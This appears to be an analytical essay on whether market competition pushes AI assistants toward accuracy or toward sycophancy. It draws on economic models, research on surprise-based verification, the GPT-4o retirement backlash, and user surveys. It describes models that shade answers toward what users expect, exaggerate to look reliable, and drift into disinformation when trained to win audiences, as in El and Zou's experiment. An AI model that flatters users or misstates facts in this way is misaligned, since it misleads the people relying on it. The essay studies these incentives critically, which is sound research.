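Competition between newspapers lowers prices but leaves the slant unchanged when all readers share a belief, and it increases the slant when their beliefs differ. Each newspaper then slants its news beyond the beliefs of its most extreme readers, to −1.5 or +1.5, because newspapers that differ more have less need to undercut each other's prices. However, anyone who reads both gets all the facts, since each prints what the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

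The extreme positions are less likely among AI assistants because many assistants are free, so their makers have no price war to avoid. But the case in which all readers agree may describe assistants better than it does newspapers. A newspaper prints one edition for thousands of people, whereas an assistant that knows its user can adapt to that person alone. Each user is then like a market in which every reader has the same belief, where competition does not reduce slant.

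Personalisation also weakens the protection of reading both sides. Two newspapers slant in opposite directions to attract different readers, but assistants that have information about the same user may all lean towards that user's view. A user who gets the same answer from a second assistant may take the agreement as confirmation. They would learn more by asking with memory turned off and without hinting at the answer they expect.

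Both explanations for why people reward agreement have some support. Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have mistaken agreement for objectivity, much as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. Many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wanted to feel understood, which is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's assumption that readers like having their beliefs confirmed. The difference matters because showing people the truth would correct the mistake but might not change what they like.

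### Checking only the surprising answers

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) applies the idea of reputation to AI and reaches a different conclusion. It considers a company that advertises its model's best results, such as high scores in mathematics, to users who want help with something else, such as tax. The company wants the model to look equally reliable on those other tasks.

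When models answer with numbers instead of choosing between X and not-X, the incentive reverses. A very reliable model gives its own evidence a lot of weight, so its estimates can be far from what the user expected. A less reliable model should stay closer to the user's expectations, so to look reliable it has to exaggerate how much its estimates differ from them.

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $1,000 and the model's honest estimate is $1,100. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the model should give its own evidence a weight of only 0.3, while a model as good as advertised would give it 0.97. The answer that best protects the company's reputation depends on how often users check.

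| Share of answers that users check | Best answer for the company's reputation |
|---|---|
| None | $1,180 |
| A quarter | $1,119 |
| All | $1,106 |

More checking makes the answer more honest, but some exaggeration remains even if users check everything.

Sycophancy appears when people mainly check the answers that surprise them. Users then rarely check answers close to what they expected, so the company gains by moving other answers towards their expectations. Suppose the two levels of reliability are the same as before, and users never check an answer that matches their expectation but check up to a quarter of those far from it. The company does best to move about 85% of the model's answers towards what users expect and to exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

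This matches how people seem to check answers, since they usually look something up when they already suspect an error. If the theory is right, removing every reward for agreement from training wouldn't fully remove the incentive to be sycophantic. But Cheng and Reshidi model one company that chooses its policy with perfect foresight, and rivals matter only because they give it a reason to look good. Nobody has shown that developers choose such a policy or that training produces it by accident. One testable prediction is that sycophancy should fade on topics where a model is nearly as reliable as advertised.

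### Which customers a company listens to

Even when customers can see quality, a company may focus on the wrong customers. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Spence pointed out that a price carries little information about how much loyal customers value quality. A company that charges everyone the same price focuses on marginal customers, who are close to leaving, because they limit what it can charge.

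Suppose 60 customers would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant and 40 would pay up to $20. The company earns most by charging everyone $20, which brings in $2,000 a month. An improvement in accuracy would be worth $4 a month to each of the first 60 customers and $1 to each of the other 40, for a total of $280. But the company can raise its price only to $21 without losing the 40, so it would earn only $100 more. If the improvement costs $200 a month, the company won't invest in it.

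The result depends on who is close to leaving. If the 40 were programmers who valued the improvement at $4, the company could charge $24 and earn an extra $400. It can also sell the better answers separately to the people who value them. OpenAI did something like this when it kept its router only for Plus and Pro subscribers. Spence's model assumes a monopoly. Rivals give more customers somewhere else to go, but a company still has the most reason to please undecided customers.

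OpenAI's response to competition in late 2025 partly fits this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Changes in that figure come from people who might or might not open ChatGPT on a given day, not from those who already rely on it for work every day.

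More accurate answers could help meet a target for daily use. But the complaint that users weren't connecting with a safer model suggests that competition was working against OpenAI's earlier efforts to make ChatGPT less validating. Competition doesn't seem to have caused a general return to flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy across models since 2024.

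Altman's "code red" in December is more mixed evidence, since its aims included reliability as well as speed and personalisation. But OpenAI withdrew the router in the same month, reportedly because free users disliked waiting. The company chose speed over careful reasoning for these users, who could most easily go elsewhere.

Neither episode closely resembles the competition in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which rivals keep a publisher honest by exposing its errors. OpenAI was reacting to Google's progress and to its own usage figures. Companies do respond to rivals where they can see they are behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used data from Arena and OpenRouter and found that developers improved more in categories where they lagged. The leading models became more closely matched, while usage spread across more of them. Such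 rivalry can improve accuracy if a leaderboard measures it, but it can't expose errors that voters miss.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly to win customers, votes or attention. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

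For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

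The table shows the results for text feedback. The second column is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50%. The other columns show how often its messages misrepresented the product in the sales task or contained disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Extra wins (points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
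| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Success and falsehood both increased in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity didn't always require spreading more of it.

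The increases are also smaller than the best-known figures suggest. El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate went from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. They also present a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

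Simulated audiences may not react as people do, so El and Zou asked real people which of Llama's sales pitches would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in appeal held for people too. But they were only reading about the product. A customer who bought headphones for a feature the product lacked could return them, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future.

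The experiment therefore shows what competition rewards when the audience never learns the truth, which is also when news models predict the most distortion. It can't show what happens in a market with returns, reviews and repeat customers. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated bidding contest drifted towards deceptive strategies, but it likewise warns that its simulation may not capture long-term reputation. A more informative version of either experiment would let some of the audience discover which claims were false before the next round, and measure how many would have to do so for honest competitors to win.

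### When rival AI advisers serve users

Some recent theoretical results are more encouraging. Collina and colleagues proved that competing providers can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned model would, even if every provider has its own agenda. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests is close to the user's own.

The example of medical models sponsored by drug companies shows why this works. Suppose a patient would get a benefit of 6 from drug A and 8 from drug B. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 3 if she prescribes its rival's. If the doctor learns the truth and switches from A to B, the patient gains 2, company A loses 4 and company B gains 8. The companies' average gain is also 2, because their biases cancel out. So whenever the truth would help the patient, at least one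 company gains if its model tells the doctor the truth.

Competition doesn't cancel out biases that all the companies share. If every AI company benefits when users come back daily, or when its model sounds confident, no rival has a reason to correct the resulting faults. Competition should therefore work better against an assistant that favours one company's products than against flattery or confident guessing.

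The proofs also assume that users understand how each model behaves. In one version, the user tries every model, works out which will serve them best and then uses only that one. A business that tests models on its own work can come close to this. But someone who can't tell which answers are false will have trouble choosing the right model, however many there are.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* relies on the same assumption to show that personalised models can help. When companies can treat each user separately, they have to compete for each one, and under a condition like the one above, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model. If each company must offer everyone the same model, it may withhold information that would help some users because it dislikes what others would do with it. In one example, users learn essentially nothing. Personalised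 assistants may still tell people what they want to hear, because competing harder for each user's choice improves accuracy only if the user can recognise it.

A second source can also introduce its own distortions. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models one or two biased sources that know the facts and can misreport them, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the reader if the newcomer's penalty for lying is high enough, but a sufficiently sceptical reader may do better with a single source. By this reasoning, new AI companies would help users most if false answers damaged the companies' reputations or exposed them to legal claims, but neither is likely when nobody notices the errors.

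Users could instead have AI agents keep track of which providers to trust. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that collect recommendations from several platforms, each of which can exaggerate how well its suggestion fits the user. If the agents keep no record of past exaggeration, one stable outcome is that every platform claims a perfect fit. No platform can then gain by claiming less, and the user's choice is no better than random.

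A user can keep a record of how good each platform's suggestions turned out to be and discount its future claims accordingly, but this takes time. If each platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount, the number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's current platform gives them a value of 0.5 per choice, and they gain access to one platform worth 1 and 18 worth nothing, all claiming to be perfect. Over the first ten choices, they get at most 0.15 on average, down from 0.5.

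Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations. In an invented market, users with such agents eventually did better than if they had stayed with their original platform. In a market based on Amazon data, the records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than before. These agents also had the advantage of learning the true value of everything they chose, whereas someone who asks about history doesn't learn whether the answer is true unless somebody looks it up.

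## Switching and complaint

Customers who find that a product has got worse can stop using it or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When customers leave, a company sees its sales fall but has to guess why. When they complain, they usually explain what is wrong, but only some of them bother, and the company can't be sure that the rest agree.

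Exit can also weaken voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's explanation of why Nigeria's railways performed so poorly despite competition from trucks. The businesses with the most reason to complain had quickly switched to trucks, and managers didn't care much about the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways. An AI company could likewise lose its most useful critics if the users who mind errors most are the first to leave.

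People seem to complain more when they have fewer alternatives. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021) studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. Worse service led to more tweets, and the increase was larger for airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. Passengers may find it harder to avoid such an airline, or may expect it to try harder to keep them.

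### How easily users switch

Users of AI assistants have plenty of alternatives. In Awan and colleagues' survey of seven assistants, 82% of 170 active users had used at least two in the previous six months, and 53% had used at least three. The researchers conclude that switching takes almost no effort, because users can open a rival in another browser tab. Most of these people were heavy users, so other people probably try fewer assistants.

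People can use a second assistant without leaving the first. Someone who stops trusting ChatGPT on history may ask Claude instead and still use ChatGPT to write emails. OpenAI then gets slightly fewer messages but has just as many active users, and can't easily tell that its history answers were the problem.

People also seem attached to the assistant they tried first. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who had started with it gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. By comparison, the overall averages for the three highest-rated assistants differed by only 0.02. Both groups were rating the same product, so better answers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Habit may explain it, but people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have stopped using it before the survey.

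Memory makes it harder to leave an assistant, because users would have to explain their job, family and preferred style again to a new one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research on online platforms arguing that customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes. Users still want more memory. When Awan and colleagues asked what feature people most wished for, 12% of 159 responses mentioned long-term memory and 9% mentioned better factual accuracy.

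Suppose a rival assistant would cut errors from 20 a year to 10 for both the programmer, who notices eight errors in ten, and the history enthusiast, who notices one in ten. If each error does $2 of harm, switching is worth $20 a year to each of them, but the programmer sees a benefit of $16 and the enthusiast a benefit of $2. If setting up the new assistant is $10 worth of trouble, the programmer leaves and the enthusiast stays. If losing what the old assistant remembers about them raises that to $18, both stay, although both would gain by leaving.

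By contrast, users notice a price rise. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and 14% said they would stop using AI tools altogether, though people may not do what they say. If errors rose by 25%, the history enthusiast would get 25 wrong answers a year instead of 20, and would probably notice at most one of the extra five.

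### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, ChatGPT users reacted strongly to a change they could see. On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o, which by Wu's count had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI's launch demonstrations emphasised GPT-5's programming ability and lower hallucination rate, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Many users complained instead that it lacked GPT-4o's personality and that the rapport they had built up was lost.

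Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Others objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and promised to give notice before removing it again. The launch had also sharply cut how often subscribers could use the reasoning model, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI temporarily raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week after criticism. These complaints did help some people get more careful answers, but users had noticed the smaller allowance rather than more errors.

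Few people took part in the public campaign. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, posted between 6 and 14 August by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work, while more than half fitted none of the study's categories. OpenAI presumably also heard from customers directly and could see who cancelled, so we can't tell from the hashtag how many people the company was responding to.

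The campaigners rarely discussed leaving. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from the model, so a rival model couldn't replace it. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But people who had already left had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, so these posts probably understate how many users left.

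OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

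Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Wu found that people posted even more around the retirement in February than they had in August, but this time OpenAI didn't give in, so the volume of complaint can't fully explain why the first protest succeeded. By February the newer models offered some of the warmth people had asked for, and most users had moved to them, so OpenAI had less to lose. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 published *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"), which describes a new proposal that OpenAI release the model so that people could run it without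 the company's help.

### Why errors cause fewer protests

People who liked GPT-4o all lost it on the same day and knew that OpenAI had removed it. Those who receive wrong answers have much less in common. One might get a false date and another an invented citation, and neither knows whether the assistant has become less accurate or they were unlucky.

Suppose an assistant has a million users who each ask 20 questions a week. One update changes its personality and upsets 5,000 of them, who notice almost immediately. Another raises its error rate from 5% to 6%, which adds 200,000 wrong answers a week. If users notice one error in ten, a typical user goes from noticing an error about every ten weeks to about every eight. The second update may do far more harm, but hardly anyone could tell from their own experience that anything had changed.

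People complain about errors when asked. Of the 170 responses about frustrations that Awan and colleagues collected, 22% mentioned hallucination and only 3% mentioned sycophancy. A company that asks its users will learn that they dislike false answers, but users can't report the false answers they didn't notice.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined how Reddit users react to new models, using 668,063 posts from 20 forums between October 2022 and December 2025. An AI model classified the posts as positive, neutral or negative. After the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points. People complained about losing GPT-4o, broken writing and coding workflows, and inconsistent behaviour. GPT-5.1 partly reversed this rise, more because complaints faded than because people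 were enthusiastic.

GPT-5's lower hallucination rate didn't prevent this reaction, though Reddit users may still have cared about accuracy. They could see at once that GPT-5 was less warm or had broken a workflow. To see that it made fewer mistakes, they would have had to check many answers, and the errors it avoided were even harder to notice than the ones it made.

Even complaints about reliability are often about access to the model rather than the accuracy of its answers. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, the share of negative posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 points, the largest increase in the study. Many of these posts were about error messages, downtime and failed attempts to use the model.

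In its announcement about GPT-4o, OpenAI also listed personality, creativity, unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy replies as areas that users had said needed work. The list didn't include factual errors. OpenAI may have left out other complaints because the announcement was partly addressed to people upset about losing GPT-4o, but everything it did mention is easy to notice in a single reply.

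### Customers who can see errors

Programmers are in a better position to reward accuracy, since faulty code often fails when they run it. Their reactions on Reddit suggest that they do. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the share of positive posts about its models rose by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative ones fell by 10.5, the most favourable change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found. The topics that grew most were about programming. Complaints about unreliable or inconsistent behaviour, which had been common before the release, became less frequent.

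Anthropic made Claude Code, its programming tool, generally available when it released Claude 4. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the reaction to the combination, and users may have liked the tool's convenience as much as the model's accuracy. The longer trend is consistent with programmers rewarding a product that works. Between late 2023 and late 2025, positive posts rose from about 20% to 35% of posts about Anthropic's models, and negative posts fell from 49% to 27%. Negative posts about OpenAI's models became more common over the study period.

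Awan and colleagues' respondents also rated Claude 4.00 out of 5 for technical and analytical tasks and Gemini 3.19, a difference too large to put down to chance. They rated ChatGPT 3.65, and Claude's lead over it was less certain. A company that measured only overall satisfaction would have missed that possible lead.

Businesses can also test models before they buy. Suppose an insurer tries two models on 400 old claims for which it knows the right decision. One gets 40 wrong and the other 20, a difference unlikely to be luck. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and each mistake costs it $50, the better model saves it $25,000 a year. The history enthusiast has no set of known answers to test models against and doesn't lose money on each mistake.

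There is little direct evidence on what businesses select for. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. Most of the companies used several models at once. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic. Market share also can't show whether customers chose Anthropic for accuracy, programming tools or something else. The survey does suggest that businesses are willing to switch when they prefer a rival. The OpenRouter data, in which lower prices barely increased a model's use, also suggest that developers care about more than price.

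OpenAI gives business customers time to compare models when it changes them. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these customers can keep selected older models for a limited period if their work depends on them. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also choose a version that stays fixed until OpenAI withdraws it. The earliest fixed version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, was due to remain available until 23 October 2026. The later version that ChatGPT users had been talking to never became a fixed version, according to Wu, and OpenAI withdrew it from developers four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

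Some professionals have to care about accuracy because somebody else checks their work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and at first stood by it. Opposing lawyers look up citations because they gain by finding a false one, so a lawyer is far more likely to learn of an invented case than a student is to learn of an invented book. The risk of a fine also gives lawyers more reason to pay for a model that makes fewer such errors. The legal test developed with Harvey measures this kind of error, and a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit.

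### Whether everyone else benefits

These customers are the basis of a strong case that the market works. Companies want their business, and people who can't recognise errors can benefit from the demands of those who can, just as shoppers who never compare prices benefit from those who do. OpenAI's free GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both give fewer wrong answers than the models before them. The response to the GPT-4o protest also shows that a company can change course within days when it believes enough customers are unhappy.

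The comparison with shoppers works only if everyone gets the same product. A shop that lowers its prices to attract careful customers normally lowers them for everyone, but an AI company can reserve careful answers for those who pay more, as OpenAI did with its router. OpenAI describes longer reasoning as the choice when "depth and accuracy matter more".

The demanding customers may also not test for the errors that affect other users. A programmer or an insurer, for example, wouldn't notice if the same model invented a quotation from a medieval chronicle. Luna's improvement doesn't prove that these customers' demands helped everyone else, since OpenAI may have wanted to improve its free product anyway.

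One way to find out would be to compare free and paid models over several releases, on questions businesses test heavily and on questions they don't. If both kinds of model improved on both kinds of question, business customers' demands could plausibly be helping everyone. If the free models improved mainly on programming, or fell further behind on history and health, fewer people would be benefiting. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this comparison. In Awan and colleagues' survey, free and paying ChatGPT users were about equally satisfied, at 3.72 and 3.87, which could mean that the answers were equally good or that people couldn't see the difference.

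Paid plans may also reduce the pressure to improve free ones. Hirschman worried that parents who cared most about education would move their children to private schools, and public schools would lose the people most likely to demand improvements. Similarly, a free user who keeps noticing mistakes in ChatGPT's answers may buy a subscription to get longer reasoning, and then has little reason to complain about the free version. Unlike a public school that loses a pupil, OpenAI gains a paying customer from the switch.
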